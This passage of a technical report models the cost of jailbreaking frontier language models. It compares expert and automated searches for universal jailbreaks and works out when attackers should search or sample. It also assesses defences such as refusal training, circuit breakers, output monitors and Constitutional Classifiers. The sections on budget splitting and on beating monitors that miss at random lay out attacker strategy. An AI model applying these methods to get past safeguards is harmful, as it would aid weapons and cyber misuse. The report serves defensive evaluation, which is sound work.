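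Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the same two companies, also resisted every candidate. A new version does not always improve on the last. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's candidates fell from 10 to none in the biological domain, but stayed about the same or rose in the other four.

OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6 Astra, which these tests did not cover. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that search has become harder, but a refusal rate on a set of test prompts does not measure the cost of finding a new prompt that works.

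### Search by people

The best figures for human search come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the cooperation of their developers. It records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second.

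Much of that difference arises because the experts used an already public jailbreak on the first model, which took 10 minutes, but had to develop a new one for the second, which took 7 hours. These experts do this work every day, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

The time also depends on what the attacker asks for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. An evaluator should time each domain separately, because an average would hide the weakly defended ones.

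People searching for a jailbreak can find one even when a fixed set of candidates fails. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a universal jailbreak that AISI developed in six hours and that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI found nothing on the same model with 1,500 candidates, though OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, so the two groups may have faced different defences. At an assumed $150 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $900.

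The same contrast appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

AISI's testers, unlike ordinary attackers, could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the system that checks for harmful content. They also saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt, whereas an outsider sees only that an attempt failed and has to guess why. The published times therefore show how long experts take with good feedback, and outsiders would probably need longer. A developer could measure the difference by giving equally skilled testers different levels of access and comparing their times.

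Bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, come closer to ordinary conditions. According to XOOMAR on the developer site DEV Community, Anthropic ran one for Claude Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours, and no one found a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a constant rate, then by the same calculation as before, the average search would take more than about 330 hours, with 95% confidence.

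That assumption makes the defence look stronger than it is. If 100 people each spend 10 hours, many of them will try the same obvious ideas, so together they will test fewer distinct ideas than one experienced team would in 1,000 hours. A company that reports a bounty should give the number of participants and the hours each one worked, as well as the total hours.

Few companies could supply such figures. Gleave notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

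Public claims of success are hard to use to estimate the effort of finding a reliable prompt, because the claimant and the developer may disagree about what was found. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the answers had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Such claims also rarely include the hours spent or the number of failed attempts.

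### Search by AI models

An AI model can search for a prompt in place of a person. It writes a prompt, reads the reply and a score for how close it came, and tries again. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how the outcome depends on the abilities of the attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would agree to attack, and tested them against 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used up to four published search methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with at most 25 attempts per request.

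The attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, success depended on the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's score and the target's. Success was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target and fell quickly once the target was more capable.

Panfilov and colleagues described this with a straight line for each target:

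log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a + b × gap

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a success rate. For example, if a growing gap lowers the left side from 0 to −2, the ASR falls from 50% to 12%.

They then treated human attackers as having a fixed score of 89.8% and used the curve to predict that people would become steadily less effective as models improved.

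AISI's results do not fit that prediction well. In data from a public competition between human attackers, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Davies credits the recent gains to the effort companies put into safeguards rather than to smarter models. Panfilov and colleagues also found some support for this view, since four early Llama models resisted much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Panfilov's experiment also stopped after 25 attempts per request, whereas AISI's experts work for hours. A large capability gap may slow the search without making it impossible.

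By 2026, developers were running automated searches on a much larger scale. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of A100-class GPU time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the search found, so the cost per jailbreak is unknown. The company also trained GPT-Red, an AI attacker that learns new strategies by practising against other models and is strongest at prompt injection.

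OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from its search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that each take up to hundreds of steps. With the blocking systems off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak. AISI's experts still found others, which suggests that even a very large automated search can miss what a skilled person with good feedback will find.

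These results are compatible with the pattern Panfilov and colleagues found. OpenAI can attack a model with an equally capable one, but outsiders have more trouble doing so because models with safety training usually refuse to take part. Outsiders therefore tend to depend on open models, whose safety training they can remove. The effort they need for automated search depends on how far open models lag behind the target. That effort should fall for every existing model each time a stronger open model appears, so evaluators should repeat the measurement when that happens, even if the target has not changed.

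### When attackers share what they find

The first person to find a reliable prompt has to do the whole search, but anyone who copies it only has to locate it and check that it works. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe tests they ran in May 2026 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from a Chinese company, using requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request, and using it took about 15 minutes.

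They also developed two jailbreaks of their own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and worked on 99.6% of requests. Search was quick on this model even for someone developing a new jailbreak, but copying an existing one cut the time by a factor of three to ten.

The time it takes to copy a jailbreak depends on how many published ones still work. If checking one takes 15 minutes and one in ten works, a copier spends 150 minutes on average, much less than the 7 hours AISI needed to invent a jailbreak for a well-defended model. If only one in a hundred works, the average rises to 25 hours and copying no longer saves an expert time, although a novice may have no alternative.

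Timm and colleagues reworked most of the published ideas they used, which takes more work than pasting a prompt but less than starting from scratch. A company can end the reuse of a prompt by patching a model it runs itself, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, it cannot patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for those copies keeps working indefinitely.

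Sharing a prompt also lowers the cost per answer. If a search costs $300 and the finder uses the prompt for ten answers, the search adds $30 to the cost of each. If 100 people each get ten answers from the prompt before it stops working, the search adds 30 cents per answer. A safety team that divides the search cost by one attacker's answers will overestimate how much search deters attackers as a group.

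An attacker profile therefore needs two estimates of search effort, one for inventing a jailbreak and one for copying an existing one. The second applies to most hobbyists and to any group that trains its members in methods others have found. A developer can measure it before each release by trying the jailbreaks already in circulation, including those written for its previous model. The 15-minute test would have found the problem in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

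## Predicting how an attacker will divide a budget

An attacker with a limited budget has to divide it between improving a prompt and drawing answers from it. An evaluator can predict that division from five quantities: how much of the budget the search uses, how much each attempt uses, the probability that an attempt succeeds before the search, the same probability after it, and the number of answers the attacker needs.

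### One budget for both kinds of effort

Beyer and colleagues describe an attack as a series of T steps. At step t the attacker draws n_t answers from the current prompt, where n_t can be zero, and pays to improve the prompt. The attacker chooses T and every n_t to get the most harmful answer possible, subject to

Σ (cost of improving the prompt at step t + n_t × cost of one answer) ≤ B

where the sum runs over all steps and B is the budget. They measure costs in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

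Existing attacks are special cases of this scheme. Best-of-N makes one random change at each step and draws one answer. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to adjust a string of text attached to the request. It usually takes hundreds of steps and then draws a single answer, and drawing that answer uses less than 0.01% of the compute.

Beyer and colleagues ran five search methods on 100 HarmBench requests against four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They saved the prompt from every step and drew many answers from each, so they could work out afterwards what any division of the budget would have achieved. One GCG step used as much computing as drawing 92 answers, and the figure ranged from 35 to 392 across the five methods. A 250-step GCG search therefore uses as much computing as drawing 23,000 answers, and drawing another 200 at the end adds less than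 1% to the total.

Shifting compute from search to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute. An attacker could match the harm from a full search followed by one answer with the least compute by searching less and drawing 100 to 200 answers, which cut compute by up to a factor of 100. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was close to 500, the largest number tested. It made little difference whether the attacker drew all the answers at the end or spread them over the steps.

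Sampling did so well partly because most of the search methods hardly improved the prompt. GCG did improve it, but mainly by reducing refusals. When the model complied, its answers were about as likely to be harmful as before. A search that only reduces refusals is limited by how often the remaining answers are useful. If only 30% of them are, removing every refusal raises p no higher than 0.3.

The experiment models an attacker who wants one harmful answer to a request and runs a new search each time. This attacker needs only computing power to draw 500 answers and faces no penalty for being caught. GCG also needs the model's weights, which users of a commercial service do not have. When Ehghaghi and colleagues took text that GCG had optimised on one open model and used it against another, it succeeded on only 15% of requests within ten attempts.

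### Other ways to count the cost

The type of search mattered in other comparisons too. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four families of attack on a common FLOPs scale: mathematical optimisation, prompts refined by a language model, selection from many samples, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine prompts. Prompting-based attacks tended to achieve more than optimisation-based ones with the same amount of computing. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful content, so the best division of a budget may also depend on the request.

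Wang and colleagues fitted each attack with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Its formula is A(1 − e^(−C/s)), where C is the computing spent, A is the highest success the attack can reach and s sets how quickly success rises. The attacker has 63% of the possible gain after spending s and 95% after spending 3s. Beyond that point, additional computing is better spent on another method or another model.

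Ehghaghi and colleagues found that reaching a 50% ASR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, took about 23 trillion FLOPs with ready-made templates, 39 trillion with a language model that revised the prompt after each reply, and 400 trillion with GCG. The figure for templates leaves out the work of the people who wrote them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) note in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that an attack which looked up finished jailbreaks in a table would count as using zero FLOPs. FLOPs therefore measure the effort of an attacker who copies a method better than that of an attacker who has to invent one.

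For attackers of commercial models, attempts may be scarcer than computing power, because companies limit requests and close accounts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 11 attacks at equal numbers of attempts on the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a search in which a language model explored and pruned a tree of prompts had an attack success rate of 60.5% after 5 attempts, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 attempts, best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%.

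Sampling overtook search on only some models. After 100 attempts, best-of-N also led on two open models from OpenAI, but on GPT-4o it reached only 54.5%, against 85.0% for the tree search. The most efficient method overall needed an average of 3.9 attempts per request, which it achieved by having its own language model rewrite the prompt, often several times, before sending anything to the target. The extra rewriting is worthwhile for an attacker who has only one account to lose, but not for one who can make attempts freely.

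Comparing attack methods at unequal budgets can make a method look stronger or weaker than it is. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, warns that a method's higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or a larger search budget.

### How search and sampling help each other

Hughes and colleagues measured how much a better starting prompt reduces the sampling an attacker needs to do. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best-of-N took 6,000 attempts per request to reach an attack success rate of 74%. With a long prefix, designed to work with many requests, in front of each one, it reached the same rate in 274 attempts. That is about 22 times fewer, although the paper gives the improvement as 28-fold.

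The prefix alone worked on only 6.3% of requests, so an evaluator who tried it once per request might have dismissed it. Its length also made each attempt more expensive. If attempts cost ten times as much with the prefix, using it would only cut the total cost by about half.

Beyer and colleagues found an even clearer case with a version of Llama 2 7B that had extra training to recover from a harmful start to an answer. Five GCG steps followed by 50 answers succeeded on 4% of requests, as did 250 steps followed by one answer. But 250 steps followed by 50 answers succeeded on 52%, so a test that increased only one kind of effort would have missed most of the risk.

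On Llama 3.1 8B, a short search raised the ASR more per unit of compute than a long one. Sampling 50 answers to the plain request gave an ASR of 46%, and sampling 1,000 gave 65%. Five steps of a GCG variant followed by 50 answers reached 64%. Each step takes as much compute as sampling 92 answers, so this attack used the equivalent of about 510 answers, roughly half the compute of sampling 1,000. Extending the search to 250 steps raised the ASR to 84% but took about 45 times as much compute in total.

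Within sampling, Biroli studied the smaller decision of whether to repeat a variation of the request or try a new one. In Biroli's model, each request has a limit on how well any variation can work. After enough failures, the current variation is probably a poor one, and repeating it further gains little. With the fitted values, this happens after roughly 2 repeats on Llama-3.1-8B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. If creating a new variation uses less of the budget than sampling an answer, as is usually true of random changes to the text, the attacker has no reason to repeat a variation at all.

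### Why automated methods look weak and experts look strong

Most of the automated methods that Beyer and colleagues tested barely improved a prompt, yet the FAR.AI expert in Timm and colleagues' experiment found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Much of the gap comes from how the two experiments account for search effort. Beyer and colleagues count the effort of each search against a single request, which favours sampling. Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, so the effort of finding one can be spread over many answers.

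The searches also started from different material. FAR.AI's expert combined known techniques, most of which other people had refined. Beyer and colleagues noticed a similar head start in AutoDAN, one of their five methods, which begins with handwritten templates. On two of the four models, the templates were already very effective at the first step, so the automated search had little to add. In both experiments, people had done much of the useful searching beforehand, and neither total includes that work.

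The searcher's ability matters too. For one of the methods, Beyer and colleagues based their cost estimate on using Vicuna 13B, a small older model, as the attacker. Earlier results from Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a more capable attacker should do better, and they also found that an attacking model's success correlated more closely with its knowledge of social sciences such as psychology than with its knowledge of science and mathematics. An experienced tester may have a similar advantage in judging what will persuade a model.

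These explanations are plausible but untested because nobody has given an expert and an automated method the same budget on the same models. The closest recent evidence is in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, where Franco used open models to search for prompts against Claude. In a tree search of up to three rounds, just over half of the successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. A longer search of this kind would probably have added little.

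The advantage of learning from the replies also varied between versions of the same model. On Fable 5, the tree search succeeded on 5.0% of requests and a single persuasive rewording on 0.4%. On Fable 5.1, the figures were 8.8% and 7.6%, so search had almost no advantage. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the change. Developers should still remeasure the benefit of search for each release.

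### When a search pays for itself

Suppose an attacker needs k answers, each attempt costs c, and an attempt with the current prompt succeeds with probability p0. Sampling then costs kc/p0 on average. If the attacker first spends F on a search that raises the probability to p1, the total is F + kc/p1. Search is cheaper when

F < k × c × (1/p0 − 1/p1)

The term in brackets is the average number of attempts that the better prompt saves per answer.

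The example in the rest of this report uses c = $0.02, p0 = 0.001 and p1 = 0.75. The values of c and p0 are invented. The value of p1 is FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, treated here as the chance of success on every request. Each answer costs $20 on average without a search and less than 3 cents with the better prompt, a saving of $19.97.

The example takes two values of F from FAR.AI's measurements, described in the previous section. At $278, the average spending per universal jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro, search becomes the cheaper option at 14 answers. At $14,200, the lower bound for the two strongest models, it becomes cheaper at about 711. If F is instead the modelled cost of a first jailbreak on Gemini, $307 to $581 depending on the domain, the break-even point is between 16 and 30 answers.

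The search can save money even if the prompt it finds is not very reliable. If the prompt works one time in 100 instead of three times in four, the break-even at $278 rises only from 14 answers to 16, because most of the saving comes from improving on the 1-in-1,000 success rate. An attacker who needs a few dozen answers may therefore settle for a mediocre prompt if it is much cheaper to find. An evaluator who measures only the cost of universal jailbreaks would overestimate how much this attacker has to spend.

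The break-even number of answers depends heavily on p0. At F = $14,200, it is about 7,200 if p0 is 0.01 and 72 if p0 is 0.0001. If requests differ in difficulty, 1/p0 should be E[1/p], the average of 1/p over the requests the attacker needs answered.

If the improved prompt is longer and costs more to send, the condition becomes F < k(c0/p0 − c1/p1), where c0 is the cost of sending the prompt used before the search and c1 is the cost of sending the improved one.

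An attacker who samples random variations pays much less for further answers to the same request than for the first. At the 20% repeat rate that Hughes and colleagues found, the first answer in the example costs $20 and each further one costs 10 cents. For such an attacker, k is therefore closer to the number of different requests than to the number of answers.

### Three illustrative attackers

The table applies the example to one attacker of each type, with F = $278. The numbers of answers and the budgets are invented but fall within the ranges in the attacker profiles.

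| Illustrative attacker | Answers needed | Budget | Average cost by sampling | Average cost by search | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 | $20 | $20 | $278 | Samples |
| API abuser | 10,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 | $545 | Searches |
| Well-resourced group | 200 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $283 | Searches |

The hobbyist can afford 1,000 attempts, which give a 63% chance of success. If the hobbyist instead spent the same $20 searching for a reliable prompt, which costs $278 on average, the chance of finding one would be only 7%, assuming searches succeed at a constant rate. The API abuser could buy about 250 answers by sampling, far short of 10,000. The group could easily afford to sample but would pay 14 times as much as it needs to.

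These results depend more on how many answers the attacker wants than on how much money the attacker has. Sampling would still be the cheaper way for the hobbyist to get one answer with a budget of $100,000, and the group would still search with only $500. Money can matter indirectly, since a rich attacker can hire an expert who lowers F, but an evaluator cannot predict the method from the size of the budget alone.

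### What would reverse each prediction

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values.

| Illustrative attacker | Answers needed | Search cost F | Starting probability p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist searches if | 14 or more, with a larger budget | below about $20 | below 0.00007, with a larger budget |
| API abuser samples if | 13 or fewer | above about $200,000 on cost alone | above 0.37 |
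| Group samples if | 13 or fewer | above about $3,995 | above 0.014 |

Copying a jailbreak can be almost free, so the cost of search is the key input for the hobbyist. At 15 minutes per check and $10 an hour, finding a working jailbreak costs $25 on average if one in ten still works, which is slightly more than sampling. If one in five works, it costs $12.50, and the hobbyist should copy. The prediction for this attacker therefore depends on what fraction of the jailbreaks in circulation still work on the model.

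The group's choice changes if the model is as hard to search as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol were for FAR.AI. At F = $14,200, sampling costs $4,000 and search costs at least $14,205, so even an attacker with $100,000 should sample. If p0 were below about 0.00028, the group would switch back to search. A safety team that knows p0 only to within a factor of ten cannot tell which method this group would choose, so it should test its model against both.

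The API abuser has $5,000 and must set aside $267 for the answers themselves, which leaves about $4,733 for search. If F is higher than that, the average search costs more than the attacker can spend. At F = $14,200, spending $4,733 on search has a 28% chance of finding a prompt that delivers all 10,000 answers, while sampling is likely to bring only about 250. Because $14,200 is a lower bound, the true chance could be much smaller. At 28%, an attacker who wants the highest expected number of answers would search, but one who needs at least a hundred would sample.

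A change in the price of an attempt has less effect than the formula suggests, because search also consists largely of attempts. If both kinds of attempt cost the same, the price cancels out. A search that takes A attempts then pays when

A < k × (1/p0 − 1/p1)

FAR.AI's random search on Gemini took about 2,200 screening attempts per universal jailbreak, and counting the later stages would raise this figure. At p0 = 0.001, such a search takes fewer attempts than repeating plain requests once the attacker wants about 3 answers. In the dollar calculation the threshold is 14 answers, because FAR.AI's attempts cost up to 13 cents each, while the example allows 2 cents for a plain request.

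For an attacker with a stolen key, an evaluator should use the version of the comparison that counts attempts, because this attacker pays nothing per attempt but loses access when the victim cancels the key. Search looks attractive much sooner for that attacker. Bans need a separate calculation, since an attacker may lose accounts during the search as well as afterwards.

### When the prompt improves gradually

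The break-even formula treats a search as all or nothing, but an attacker can stop partway. Continuing is worthwhile only if finding the next improvement takes less effort than it saves in sampling.

Suppose that each $50 spent on search doubles p. Each doubling halves the remaining cost of sampling, so it saves money as long as that cost is above $100. The hobbyist's sampling cost starts at $20, so the hobbyist should not search. The group's starts at $4,000, so it should buy six doublings, which raise p from 0.001 to 0.064, spending $300 on search and about $63 on sampling. The API abuser should buy nine doublings, which raise p to 0.51, spending $450 on search and about $390 on sampling.

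Real searches probably do not improve this steadily. Franco's successes came mostly in the early rounds, and Wang and colleagues' fitted curves flatten out. If each doubling takes more of the budget than the one before, attackers will stop searching sooner and make more attempts with a weaker prompt. An evaluator can estimate the stopping point, which a single figure for F does not provide, by saving the best prompt after each hour or each hundred dollars of a test search and measuring its p with repeated attempts.

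### Comparing the predictions with reported cases

The formula fits the most detailed misuse reports, although they give too few numbers for a proper test. For the spies and fraudsters with a simple excuse that works half the time, a better prompt would save about 1.3 cents per answer, with the other values from the example. They would need almost 21,000 answers to recover the cost of a $278 search.

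The AI lab that tried 12,000 techniques to extract Claude's reasoning is at the other extreme. If it wanted a million answers, the search added only 0.012 attempts per answer. The search would have reduced the total number of attempts even if it had raised the success rate from 90% to only 91%.

Several attackers in those reports moved to another model instead of searching or sampling. Suppose the illustrative group faces a model with F = $14,200 and can also use one with F = $58, FAR.AI's average for Grok 4.5. With the other values unchanged, 200 answers cost $4,000 from the stronger model and $63 from the weaker one. The group should switch unless the stronger model's help is worth at least $3,937 more to it. An evaluator who leaves out this option will overestimate the effort attackers put into well-defended models.

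A provider could test the formula on its own logs. After a refusal, users with many different dangerous requests should be more likely to rework the prompt, while users with only one should be more likely to retry it or leave. If the two groups behave alike, the number of answers needed is a poor guide to an attacker's choice, and the provider should rely on the observed behaviour instead.

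## Refusal training and output monitoring

Refusal training lowers the chance that the model writes a harmful answer, and output monitoring lowers the chance that one reaches the attacker. Both therefore reduce p, but by different amounts on different requests. These differences largely determine how well each defence works against an attacker who keeps asking.

### What refusal training does to the spread of p

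Biroli compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before refusal training, with the version trained to act as an assistant, and fitted a bell curve to −log p for each. The base version's curve has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so the typical p is 0.49 and about two thirds of requests lie between 0.35 and 0.67. The trained version's curve has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so the typical p is 0.012 and about two thirds of requests lie between 0.002 and 0.07.

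Training thus made the typical request about 40 times harder, and it also made difficulty vary more between requests. The middle two thirds spanned a factor of less than 2 before training and a factor of 34 afterwards. The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. The figures rely on Granite Guardian, the judge whose flags were mostly wrong in Biroli's audit, and Biroli chose the strength of the random noise separately for each model. Training a model as an assistant also involves more than teaching it to refuse, so refusal training may not account for all of the change.

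Biroli's equations imply that, for the same typical p, a wide spread in p across requests makes a model safer against large numbers of attempts and weaker against small ones. In an invented example, p is 0.001 for every request on an even model. On an uneven model, p is 0.1 for half the requests and 0.00001 for the other half, which gives the same average on a logarithmic scale.

| Attempts per request | ASR, even model | ASR, uneven model |
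|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 51% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |

A hobbyist who gives up after ten attempts does far better against the uneven model. To stop this attacker, the developer has to find the easy requests and train the model to refuse them. If training cut the chance of success per attempt on these requests from 0.1 to 0.01, the success rate after ten attempts would fall from 33% to about 5%, but the rate after 1,000 attempts would hardly change.

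A heavy sampler does better against the even model, especially if the plan needs several specific answers. With 10,000 attempts at each of ten random requests, this attacker would almost certainly get all ten answers from the even model but would have a 0.2% chance of getting all ten from the uneven one. An attacker who does not need specific answers can choose requests from the easy half.

A model that refuses unevenly is therefore acceptable only if the requests that are easiest to get answered are the less dangerous ones. Larsen's finding that one small model wavered most on copyrighted text and least on self-harm gives some support for this. But the test could record at most 20 refusals in a row for a prompt, which shows only that p, the chance that the model complies on a single attempt, is probably below 14%. The test therefore identifies the easy requests but can't establish how hard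 the others are.

### Circuit breakers

The 2024 best-of-N experiment tested circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal signals leading to harmful text, so that the model stops even after it has begun to comply. After 10,000 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues had succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, compared with 94% against Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model without them. After tuning the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), they succeeded on 67% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial system that combined circuit breakers with undisclosed defences.

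The defence raised the share of requests left unanswered from 6% to 48%, a large gain against a persistent attacker, but it still failed on about half the test set. It also changed which requests were hard. The defended model's difficulty ranking correlated with those of the other models at only 0.3 to 0.5, lower than for most other pairs. After changing a defence, an evaluator should therefore measure p again on every request, including those that looked safe before.

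### Output monitoring as a second gate

With a monitor in place, an attempt succeeds only if the model writes a harmful answer and the monitor misses it. If the monitor misses each harmful answer independently with probability m, an attempt's chance of success falls from p to p × m, and the attacker needs on average 1/m times as many attempts. With p = 0.001 and m = 0.05, the average rises from 1,000 attempts to 20,000.

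Many monitors make systematic errors. A monitor may always detect one kind of content and always miss another. More sampling then doesn't help the attacker get content of the kind the monitor detects, so the attacker has to search for a prompt that produces the answer in a form the monitor misses.

Both kinds of monitor can have the same average miss rate. In the next table, p is 0.001 for every request and each monitor misses 5% of harmful answers overall. The first misses 5% of the harmful answers to each request. The second misses every harmful answer to 5% of the requests and none to the rest.

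| Attempts per request | ASR, no monitor | ASR, random misses | ASR, fixed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 39% | 5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 5% |

A test of 1,000 attempts would hardly distinguish the two monitors, although one fails almost completely against an attacker who can make 100,000 attempts and the other still works.

A monitor with random misses also affects the choice between search and sampling. At the illustrative prices from the previous section, it raises the average cost of an answer by sampling from $20 to $400. A hobbyist with $20 now has a 5% chance of success instead of 63%. If an attacker can still find a reliable prompt for $278, perhaps by searching on a model without a monitor, searching is now cheaper even for a single answer, where previously the break-even point was 14 answers. If the attacker has to search through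 the monitor and repeat every test 20 times, the search also costs 20 times as much, and the break-even point stays at 14. The monitor therefore makes sampling too expensive for the hobbyist but gives better-funded attackers more reason to search, or to copy a prompt from someone who has.

### Telling the two kinds of monitor apart

The developer can tell random misses from fixed ones by resampling. The monitor first has to run without blocking anything, only recording its verdicts. The evaluator then takes requests whose harmful answers the monitor has flagged, resends the same prompts until each request has produced, say, 100 new harmful answers, and counts how many of those the monitor would have let through.

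If the monitor missed 5% of answers at random, it would flag all 100 answers for only 0.6% of requests. If it flags all 100 for most requests, its misses are concentrated in the remaining requests. The evaluator should also include requests on which the monitor has flagged nothing, since it may miss every answer to those. As with p, 100 answers without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate m of up to about 3%, so the most dangerous requests need more than 100 answers.

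Collecting 100 harmful answers takes about 100,000 attempts if each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success. A version of the model without refusal training would produce them much faster, but its answers may be easier to recognise than those from a jailbreak. The evaluator should therefore repeat part of the test with working jailbreaks.

A monitor's verdict on the same text can vary, so a second pass is a separate check. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, sent identical texts to one automated judge at temperature 0 and got different verdicts in 4.7% of pairs. If a monitor varied as much, an attacker could sometimes get a blocked answer through by asking again.

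An attack may also have to pass a filter that checks the prompt before the model sees it. Multiplying the probability that an attack passes the filter by the probability that it works on the model is correct only if the attacks the filter misses are as likely to work as those it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this for two production detectors of prompt injection. The attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and those they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time, so multiplying was reasonable in that setting. Nobody has shown the same for filters that block requests about weapons.

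### The evidence from Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of monitoring. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

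They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

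Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with the answer classifier added as well. The prompt classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that would have worked, and the answer classifier about one in four of the remainder. Together they let through about one in 28, so an attacker would need about 28 times as many attempts if the misses were random.

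They were probably not entirely random. The hardest of the ten questions was answered in only 4 reports and the easiest in more than 30, so m seems to differ between questions, as p does. Refusal training had a small effect because many participants had reworded the questions to sound harmless, and it does little against requests that seem innocent.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical to deploy. It increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, but Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the human test on this version.

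Cunningham, Wei and colleagues continued this work in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new classifiers read the question and answer together, because attackers had got past the older pair by having the model write answers that made sense only to someone who had read the question. In the two-stage versions, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal signals, which takes almost no compute to run.

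The table compares four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative running cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
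| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in running cost is the clearest result. If the first system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as it did in the earlier paper, the last system adds less than 1%.

The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions. But even at the first system's rate of discovery, testers would find at most one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would find at most one almost half the time. The results show that the final system uses much less compute and is probably no weaker, but they do not show that it is harder to break than the system before it.

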